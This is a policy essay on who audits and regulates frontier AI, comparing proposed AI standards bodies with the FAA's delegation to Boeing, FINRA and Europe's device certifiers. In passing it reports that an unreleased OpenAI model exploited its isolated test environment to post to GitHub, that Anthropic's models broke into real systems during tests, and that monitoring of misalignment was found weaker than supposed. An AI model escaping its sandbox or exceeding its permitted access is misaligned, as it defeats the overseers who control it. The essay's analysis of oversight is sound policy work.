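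The accord doesn't define who may audit or what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its safety controls to judge whether they work. The other might limit the audit to a few minor risks and let customers mistake a good result for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she stands to gain from strict requirements, but the gaps she describes are real. She wants auditors to disclose their business ties to the developer, explain their methods and accept outside review of their work.

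The 2025 draft of California's Assembly Bill 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and let the public report misconduct to that agency. Registration would make it easier to identify bad auditors and keep a record of complaints. But Gujarat's auditors also needed official certification, and they still wrote false reports because the plants chose and paid them.

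The accord doesn't prevent a developer from choosing its auditor, paying it and deciding what it may examine, as the plants did in Gujarat. In one respect the accord is weaker than Gujarat's old system. Auditors there at least had to send their reports to a pollution board that could cut off a plant's electricity. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own directors, who don't have to act on bad news. An honest auditor could find a serious danger without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

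AI auditors may behave better than Gujarat's did because they have more to lose from a scandal, since a firm that approved a model shortly before it caused a disaster would become widely known for it. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors have better incentives in markets with only a few large firms, but note that even these incentives have not kept American financial reporting reliable without government oversight.

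The Gujarat reforms could be adapted to AI, but this would be harder. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign the auditors and hire a second team to repeat some of the tests. Auditors might need to stay with one developer for several years, because its systems take time to understand, and they would have to protect its secrets. Measuring the auditors' accuracy would be the hardest part. A second inspector can take another sample from the same chimney, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is hiding what it can do. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that AI tests that reliably measure what they are meant to are very hard to design. A bonus for matching the second team's results might therefore reward auditors for using the same flawed test.

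### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, published several reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for the largest review but got free use of the company's models, which it mostly used to analyse data. The lack of payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needed Anthropic's permission to access internal information.

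For the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read only the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards were good. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

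METR had far more access for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

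That estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Anthropic's index of model capabilities gave 1.9, but a version that included other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

| | October review of misalignment risk | November study of research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anthropic's internal risk report | Eleven weeks at the company, with interviews and internal data |
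| Anthropic's control over publication | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern for anyone who fears a race to build dangerous systems, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that something important is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it means.

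The access still produced information that the public would not otherwise have had. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the private version was less confident. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

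The difference matters because Anthropic uses the pace of research to judge when it needs stronger precautions. A separate November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

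Preparing for an outside review can also lead a company to find its own mistakes. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some relevant transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR's review, employees found the missing set, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

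METR's reviews show that an outside evaluator can criticize a company that controls the evaluator's access. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made only minor changes after Anthropic commented on their draft, and none to their conclusions. But Anthropic could have blocked publication, and a company with worse practices can refuse to let reviewers in. The public is therefore most likely to see reviews of the companies that have the least to hide. METR also needs an invitation to return, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with a developer even without a fee.

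A government inspector might have to keep the same evidence secret, as the NRC does with details of the attacks that nuclear plants must be able to resist. The public might not learn more than it did from METR. But the company would have to let the inspector in and could not veto an unfavourable report.

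## Private bodies that regulate under government supervision

Delegated authority gives a private body government powers, so a company can't turn away the body's inspectors as it could other private inspectors. The industry supplies most of the experts and the money. A government agency supervises the body and can overrule it or take the powers back.

Supervision works only if the agency notices when the private bodies do their job badly. If it could check everything they do, it wouldn't need them, so it has to choose what to check. In aviation, the agency based that choice largely on information from the manufacturer.

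### How Boeing's employees approve Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of an airliner before American airlines can fly it. American regulators have used private engineers for this work since before the jet age. At first the government chose these engineers and they reported to it, although the manufacturer paid their salaries. In 2009 Boeing moved to a newer arrangement, in which the FAA authorised a unit inside the company and Boeing picked and managed its members. When a member signs that a part meets the rules, the signature counts as the FAA's own.

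By 2019 Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Senate that year that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more government employees and another $1.8 billion.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines sit further forward than those on older 737s and can push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

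The first version of MCAS activated only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, when sensors showed both a steep angle between the wings and the oncoming air and a strong g-force. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and dropped the g-force requirement. The software could now move the stabiliser about four times as far, and move it again a few seconds later. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors, so a single broken sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

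FAA guidance limits how often a failure may happen, according to how bad its effects would be. The last column below assumes 350 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Class of failure | Highest acceptable frequency | In the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Once per 100,000 flight hours | About 10 times a year |
| Hazardous | Once per 10 million flight hours | About once in 10 years |
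| Catastrophic | Once per billion flight hours, and never from a single fault | About once in 950 years |

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", so the design could depend on one sensor. That classification assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. But in September 2020 the House of Representatives' transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

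The committee also found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each MAX if its pilots needed simulator training. In 2013, Boeing staff noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training, so they decided to describe it to outsiders as part of an older system. According to the meeting minutes, a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA agreed.

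Meanwhile, the FAA went from delegating 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing to delegating 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. FAA test pilots knew about that year's changes to MCAS, but the agency's main certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they didn't. The FAA also let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

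On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators blamed the design of MCAS and Boeing's assumptions about pilots, but also a badly calibrated sensor and mistakes by the airline. On 10 March 2019 another false reading caused MCAS to force down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, killing 157 people.

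A review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators concluded in October 2019 that FAA staff would probably have examined MCAS more closely if they had fully understood it. That is evidence against the way the FAA delegated, but an FAA that did all the work itself might still have approved the aircraft, because it would have depended on Boeing to explain the design. The House committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists, who wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables.

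The FAA's worst decision, which was unrelated to delegation, was to let the MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash while Boeing rewrote the software. The agency warned airlines and pilots, but its own analysts estimated after the crash that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

Delegation itself did fail in one way, because some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of warning signs and didn't pass them on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it. These employees could lose their careers by displeasing the company, while an outside auditor could lose only a client.

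### Taking powers back and returning them

Congress tightened the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of a manufacturer's unit, and members can take concerns directly to FAA staff. Managers who interfere with unit members risk fines. The FAA also can't delegate decisions about a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react, as should have happened with MCAS.

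The law didn't remove the pressure, because Boeing still paid the unit's members. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that retaliation was still possible in Boeing's reorganised unit, for example through pay.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, the panel that covers an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. All 177 people on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board found that factory workers had removed the plug and put it back without its four bolts. It blamed inadequate training and supervision at Boeing, and criticised the Federal Aviation Administration for failing to make Boeing fix a long-running problem with removed parts.

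The door plug failure resulted from a mistake in building the aircraft, not in approving its design, and it counts against the view that ending delegation is enough. Each new aircraft needs a certificate showing that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing's employees from issuing these certificates for the MAX, so a government inspector was responsible for certifying the aircraft that later lost its door plug. Someone on the assembly line could have noticed that bolts were missing, but by the time of certification the cabin wall covered the place where they should have been.

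The FAA made a similar argument when it returned some of this work to Boeing. From 29 September 2025, it let Boeing's employees issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with its own inspectors, and said this would free inspectors to watch production. Earlier that year, it had renewed the Boeing unit's authorisation for three years.

Watching production more closely makes sense, but the timing was strange. The FAA announced the change two weeks after it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, about 25 minutes of the company's 2024 revenue, for a series of safety violations. In one, a Boeing employee pressed a member of the unit to approve a MAX that the member thought didn't meet the standards, so that the company could deliver it on schedule.

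Defenders of delegation can point to aviation's overall record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that air travel worldwide killed one passenger per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, a period that includes both MAX crashes. Manufacturers' own engineers did much of the certification throughout, so delegation is compatible with a very low death rate.

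It is harder to show that delegation helped. European regulators also rely on manufacturers' staff, so there is no obvious comparison group of countries that built airliners without delegation. Aviation gets fast, public feedback. Thousands of similar aircraft fly every day, independent investigators explain crashes, and regulators can ground a bad design, as they did with the MAX after the second crash. A private regulator of pathogens or frontier AI might get its first clear evidence of a mistake from a much larger disaster.

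### FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers. It writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, inspects them and punishes violations. The law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA.

FINRA gets its money from the firms it regulates, not from taxpayers. Most of it comes from fees and some from fines. The firms elect seven members of its board, but members from outside the industry must outnumber those from within it. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, and can change them.

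FINRA can fine or suspend a broker, bar the broker from the industry, or expel a firm. A contested case first goes to a panel, usually a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry. The broker or firm can appeal to another FINRA body, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

Critics think that firms get lenient treatment from a regulator they fund. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint that FINRA favours brokerages over investors. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, says that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to obey the rules. The example company would likewise choose to pay a $15 million fine if inspectors caught it only one year in ten.

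FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors, but it labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities disputes, identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. That is a wide gap, though it doesn't prove FINRA was lenient, because the rules give a firm one chance to avoid the label by cutting staff.

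The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found another in the industry within a year. A stricter regulator would presumably have barred more of them. But the study was possible only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, whereas INPO kept its ratings of nuclear plants from people living nearby.

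FINRA's defenders answer that the SEC would do the job worse, or at least examine firms less often. The SEC regulates many investment advisers directly, so its record with them can be compared with FINRA's. SEC staff reported in 2011 that the agency had examined about 9% of these advisers in the previous year. At that rate, each would be examined about once every 11 years, while FINRA examines every brokerage at least once every four years. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without detecting his fraud, but the SEC also missed it, despite receiving six substantive complaints over 16 years.

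The figures don't settle which regulator protects investors better, because more visits don't help if the inspector is too lenient. They do show that industry money pays for more visits. An agency that depends on Congress for its budget may have too few inspectors to be strict.

### The proposal for an AI standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* argues that the United States should set up a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. The body would need a lot of money because it would compete with AI companies for staff and need enough computing power to test their largest models.

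The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis wants most members to be independent, with Turing Award winners among them, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. But the essay doesn't specify who would appoint the independent members, and that could decide how strict the body is. LeCun and Bengio have both won the award, yet a board that followed LeCun would approve models that one led by Bengio would stop.

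The body would choose benchmarks to determine which models count as "frontier". Developers would share those models for testing for up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. The body would design its first tests with the developers and later write secret ones, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. The rules would cover foreign and open models, but exempt any model below the frontier threshold.

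Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", passing them could become a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States. The body might also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

A review of up to 30 days leaves little time to examine a complicated system. METR took eleven weeks to study research speed at Anthropic, though that was a different question. A voluntary 30-day review would also add little, because in an executive order of June 2026 the government had already asked companies for up to 30 days to assess frontier models (Cameron 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*).

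A larger gap is that the review happens just before release, and a model can do harm earlier. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its isolated test environment so it could post a result on the public site GitHub. A check just before release would have come too late to prevent this. The FAA, by contrast, follows a new aircraft through years of development and requires permission for test flights.

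The order of the two stages also matters. Suppose three developers split the body's $300 million annual budget equally. While the scheme is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a result can leave, release its model anyway and stop paying its $100 million a year. The body's staff would know this when deciding how strict to be. A stockbroker, by contrast, can't leave FINRA without giving up its business.

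Hassabis's rivals mostly welcomed the idea. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers an agency modelled on the FAA, and Axios describes him and Hassabis as differing mainly over who would hold the authority. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because an FAA for AI would probably have to delegate much of its testing to the developers' own staff, for the same reasons the real FAA does.

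### The draft order

The Trump administration was working on its own version. In July 2026, Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Officials wanted to replace that summer's improvised restrictions, which Anthropic and OpenAI had called excessive. The plan was with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and it wasn't clear how the regulator would test models or what the SEC would do.

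Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation covering the companies that make the most advanced models. The order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September Trump settled for the voluntary White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making industry self-regulation Washington's official response to AI safety failures. The accord left room for later laws, so the draft order's plan could return, but as of early December there was no public sign that it had.

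OpenAI has confirmed that the standards body it is already planning with Anthropic and Google is based on Hassabis's idea. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. Without that oversight, the standards body would be an industry body like those in the chemical and nuclear industries, even though its model comes from finance.

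| | Who pays | Can a company refuse? | Who in government can overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's approval unit | Boeing | Not if it wants to sell the aircraft | The FAA |
| FINRA | Its member firms | Not if it wants to trade for the public | The SEC and the courts |
| Hassabis's body, at first | Mostly AI developers | Yes | A federal overseer |
| Hassabis's body, later | Mostly AI developers | Not if it wants to release a frontier model in the US | A federal overseer |
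| The developers' own plan | Presumably the developers | Yes | Nobody |

### Money, secrets and voluntary rules

Three former officials and policy experts, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, support the idea but think its design could ruin it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, they compare industry funding to how credit-rating agencies were paid before the 2008 financial crisis, by the companies whose bonds they rated. A majority of public members on the board would help, but the three warn that public members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

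Their solution is to separate the work of defining "safe", building the test equipment and evaluating the models. AI companies would not fund the definitions, but they could fund test equipment that every evaluator shares. This is better than funding all three from a single pool of industry money, because a developer couldn't threaten the budget of the people who define "safe". Someone else would have to pay those people, however, and Congress or a charitable foundation would have its own preferences.

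Gadinis offers a precedent from accounting, where professional bodies founded an international standards committee in 1973. It operated like a club for decades. In 2001, under pressure from the SEC, it became a board whose full-time members had to leave their firms and drew their salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009, government regulators have been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its standards, which more than 140 jurisdictions now require. But accounting standards could draw on centuries of practice, whereas Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science of testing frontier models.

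They also worry that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. One break-in could expose the secrets of ten companies at once. A flawed test would also affect every developer, because they would all pass it and release models with the same hidden fault. The body could reduce the risk from spies by testing models on the developers' own computers, but a developer could then watch the tests.

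Foreign governments might not accept the results either. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies to resist an American, industry-funded judge of international standards. But the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues, in an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), that other countries may accept an independent system more readily than one run solely by the US government. Both could be right if allies distrust American companies but distrust the US government more.

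Yoshua Bengio objects to the voluntary stage. Kahn reports that Bengio understands the practical case for it but says "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, and wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. The most important gap in Hassabis's plan is that it sets no date for the change and gives nobody the job of deciding whether the tests are good enough. Developers could delay compulsory rules for years by finding faults in the tests. A law could fix the date in advance and let the supervising agency postpone it only if it publishes its reasons, though a bad test might then become compulsory on time.

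In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, former Treasury official Graham Steele accepts that a self-regulatory body could be part of AI regulation, but not all of it. He fears a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere was blunter in September, accusing the big American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

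Hassabis's exemption for less capable models partly addresses this complaint, because a start-up would face no tests until it caught up. But it would then have to pass tests that its largest competitors had helped to write. Steele's warning applies more strongly to the developers' own plan than to Hassabis's, because FINRA works alongside the SEC, prosecutors and courts, while an AI body without federal oversight would have few such partners.

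### Constitutional limits on private power

A compulsory scheme would also have to survive a court challenge. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a law that let coal producers propose minimum prices, subject to a government commission's approval. In 2025 it allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy because a federal agency kept the final say. These rulings let private bodies help a regulator but not bind unwilling companies on their own authority.

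Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, explains why a version of FINRA for AI could run into legal problems. Expelling a firm from FINRA can end its business, much as refusing to certify a model could keep it off the market. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. The ruling was preliminary, but an AI body that blocked a release could face the same challenge.

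Giving the government more control solves the legal problem but weakens the reason for having a private body. If an agency took 60 days to review each decision to block a model, a 30-day test could become a 90-day process. The agency would also need experts who could tell whether the decision was right, and a shortage of such experts was one of the arguments for delegating.

FINRA's history followed this course. In 1934 Congress gave stock exchanges wide powers to regulate themselves, and the SEC was supposed to stay in the background. William Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Self-regulation disappointed, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change the private bodies' rules and punishments. Frazier accepts that some of this was justified, but thinks a single AI body that held every power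 would follow the same course.

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, closer federal control also gives the president more control. Hassabis's body could have a board full of independent scientists, but if the law requires a federal official to confirm each blocked release, the president may be able to fire that official. The scientists could still object in public.

Frazier would instead have private bodies do research, write standards and test models, while a federal agency would make or promptly review any decision to punish a developer or stop a release. Congress would set deadlines for those reviews and decide whether a developer could release the model with temporary safeguards while it appealed. Several "mini-FINRAs" would each answer to an agency that already knows the subject. One for cyberattacks might report to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the Department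 of Health and Human Services (HHS).

This would keep any one private body from becoming too powerful, and an error in the biology tests wouldn't spread to the others. But HHS still had no national testing strategy years after the failed coronavirus test, and no existing agency obviously specialises in models that deceive their developers or escape their control. Frazier would give questions that cross these boundaries to the Commerce Department's AI center, whose director, by Kahn's account, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. Developers might also send their models to whichever body looked most lenient, so Frazier wants a federal minimum standard for all of the bodies.

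## Competing private regulators licensed by government

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, think that letting companies choose their regulator could also make regulation better. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) first proposed this, and *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the current version. Government would decide what results it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every company would then have to buy regulation from one of these regulators.

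One of their examples is the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would license companies whose methods gave "high confidence" that a model couldn't help terrorists make such weapons. Each developer would choose a testing company, pay it and submit to its tests, and could later switch to a cheaper or quicker one. The experts would keep checking the testing companies' results, and could suspend or withdraw the licence of any that did poor work. The testing companies would compete on cost and convenience but not on safety, because all would have to meet the government's standard.

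One of the two problems Hadfield and Clark want this design to solve is a "technical deficit", meaning that governments lack the skill to turn a goal like fairness or reliability into requirements that an engineer can apply to an AI system. Investors won't fund a government department, but they might fund a company that could sell new testing tools to every developer.

The other problem is a "democratic deficit". Governments that lack technical skill tend to rely on standards written by industry engineers, even though writing the standards involves political choices, such as what counts as discrimination. The public can't easily get copies of the standards either. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that the International Organization for Standardization had published by summer 2022, and the licence forbade them to share copies. In a regulatory market, elected governments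 would make the political choices and private regulators would work out the technical details. The bioweapons example doesn't fully achieve this split, since unelected experts would decide how much confidence counts as "high".

### A voluntary version

Dean Ball wrote *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* in 2025 as a fellow at Fathom, the organisation behind several state bills on private AI verifiers. His version rewards developers for joining instead of requiring them to. A developer can opt in to a licensed private body, which publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's model can't sue the developer. This protection doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also doesn't cover the developer's own use of a model,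 for example if the model escapes from an internal test and defrauds people.

Ball compares AI to the telephone network, arguing that the victims of a phone fraud can't sue the phone company. But a phone line only carries the fraudster's voice, while an AI model might plan the fraud. If the private body's standards are too weak, the victims also lose their chance of compensation.

Protection from lawsuits is too small a reward for the example company. Lawsuits cost it at most $1 million a year on average, so it wouldn't spend $10 million a year on the precaution to avoid them. A developer that expects hundreds of ordinary lawsuits over scams and stolen data would value the protection much more, so Ball's reward should work better for common harms than for catastrophes.

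### What happened to the bills

California's SB 813 initially resembled Ball's proposal. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes a version that would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes a weaker version, in which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The bill stalled in 2025, and Fathom planned to try again with a different form of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

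Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, along with the bill on registering AI auditors. By then SB 813 no longer offered protection from lawsuits. It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to take steps towards selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in the risks of AI. The law's official summary mentions no duty for developers to use one. California has therefore adopted licensing without requiring developers to use a verifier, as Hadfield and Clark proposed, or rewarding them for doing so, as Ball proposed. This gives developers little reason to hire a strict one. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade association objected to separate Californian standards.

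An Ohio bill is closer to Ball's design. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission explains that the attorney general would license verifiers, and that courts would presume a developer wasn't liable for harm from a verified system. BillTrack50 lists no action since the bill was referred to a committee on 4 February 2026, and the bill lapses if the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of the year. Virginia passed a law in the spring that only orders a study of the idea, according to Fathom (2026). Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot programme, which Fathom also welcomed. None of these measures has run long enough to show how competing AI regulators behave, so the evidence has to come from theory and other industries.

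### Choosing the lenient regulator

Suppose ten companies like the example company must each hire one of two private regulators, which charge the same fee. The strict regulator requires the $10 million precaution, and the lenient one doesn't. Skipping the precaution leaves each company $9.5 million a year better off, so all ten will hire the lenient regulator. That regulator could raise its fee by up to $9.5 million a year per company, or $95 million in total, without losing any clients.

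The supervising agency can reverse the companies' choice by penalizing leniency. If the lenient regulator expects to pay more than $95 million a year in penalties, it has to raise its fees so much that the strict regulator becomes the better deal. The agency can also penalize the companies directly, and they will switch if each expects to lose more than $9.5 million a year.

| Agency's chance of catching the lenient regulator each year | Penalty needed if only the regulator pays | Penalty needed per company if the clients pay instead |
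|---|---|---|
| 50% | $190 million | $19 million |
| 10% | $950 million | $95 million |
| 1% | $9.5 billion | $950 million |

A private regulator is likely to be judgment-proof too. If it has $100 million to lose, including the value of its licence, the threat of losing it all won't deter the regulator unless the agency has at least a 95% chance of catching it each year. Penalizing the clients is more practical, because the example company could pay $95 million.

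Under Ball's proposal, if the government withdrew a private regulator's licence, all of its clients would lose their protection from lawsuits, so companies would have a reason to avoid a regulator known to be lax. The principle is sound, but the example company would lose only $1 million a year, and careful clients would be penalized along with careless ones. Ball admits that the penalty is a "blunt instrument", and an agency might not dare to use it on a regulator that covered half the industry.

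In their 2019 paper, Clark and Hadfield conclude that private regulators may compete by lowering their standards if government doesn't supervise them well. Credit-rating agencies, which depend on fees from the issuers whose bonds they rate, show that this worry is realistic. Clark and Hadfield explain that so many American financial rules came to depend on approved agencies' ratings that a threat to withdraw approval was hardly credible. They also cite research on S&P, one of the two largest agencies. After errors damaged its reputation, S&P recovered by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors. Brokerages can't encourage this kind of competition at FINRA, because it has no rival.

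### Breast implants and Europe's certifiers

European regulation of medical devices is a closer precedent. Since the 1990s, the maker of a risky device has needed a certificate from a "notified body", a usually private organisation that a national government has approved to check devices. The maker chooses and pays the body, and a certificate from any notified body lets it sell the device throughout the EU. There were about 80 notified bodies in 2012.

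The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, to check its breast implants. For years PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. It announced every visit in advance and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. The French government's regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported that unusually many implants were rupturing. By then, roughly 300,000 or more women worldwide had PIP implants.

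The court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. A notified body that did more would have been more expensive and inconvenient for its clients than its competitors were. But nobody has shown that PIP chose TÜV Rheinland because it was lenient, and a monopoly inspector that announced its visits could have missed the fraud too. The French regulator, which had no competitors, also took years to discover it.

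More direct evidence that regulators compete by being lenient came in 2012, when journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with faults like those of one that had been withdrawn from sale. They offered it to several notified bodies and found at least one prepared to approve it. A manufacturer needs approval from only one body, however strict the others are, because the certificate is valid throughout the EU.

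The EU responded by supervising the certifiers more closely. Experts from several countries now assess each notified body, which must make surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every five years. Many bodies gave up the work or lost their approval. The rest couldn't recheck all the existing devices in time, so in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines to as late as 2028 to keep hospitals from running short of devices. Strict supervision therefore reduced the competition that was supposed to keep regulation quick and cheap.

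Clark and Hadfield prefer an international scheme in which Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single private audit of a device maker. Government staff watch some of the audits to check the auditors. A lenient auditor would have to fool or capture several governments at once, which is an advantage over the old European system. The scheme grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 by August 2018, when it had 14 auditing organisations. This growth shows only that manufacturers like the scheme, and Clark and Hadfield thought in 2019 that it was too early to judge how well it worked.

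### Ten years without a disaster

Hadfield and Clark's design depends on measuring results. That works for self-driving cars, because minor crashes are common enough to count. For rare catastrophes, a good record is almost no evidence of safety. A plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a plant ten times as dangerous still has a 90% chance. Ten clean years at one plant can't rule out a risk of 25% a year by the usual statistical standard.

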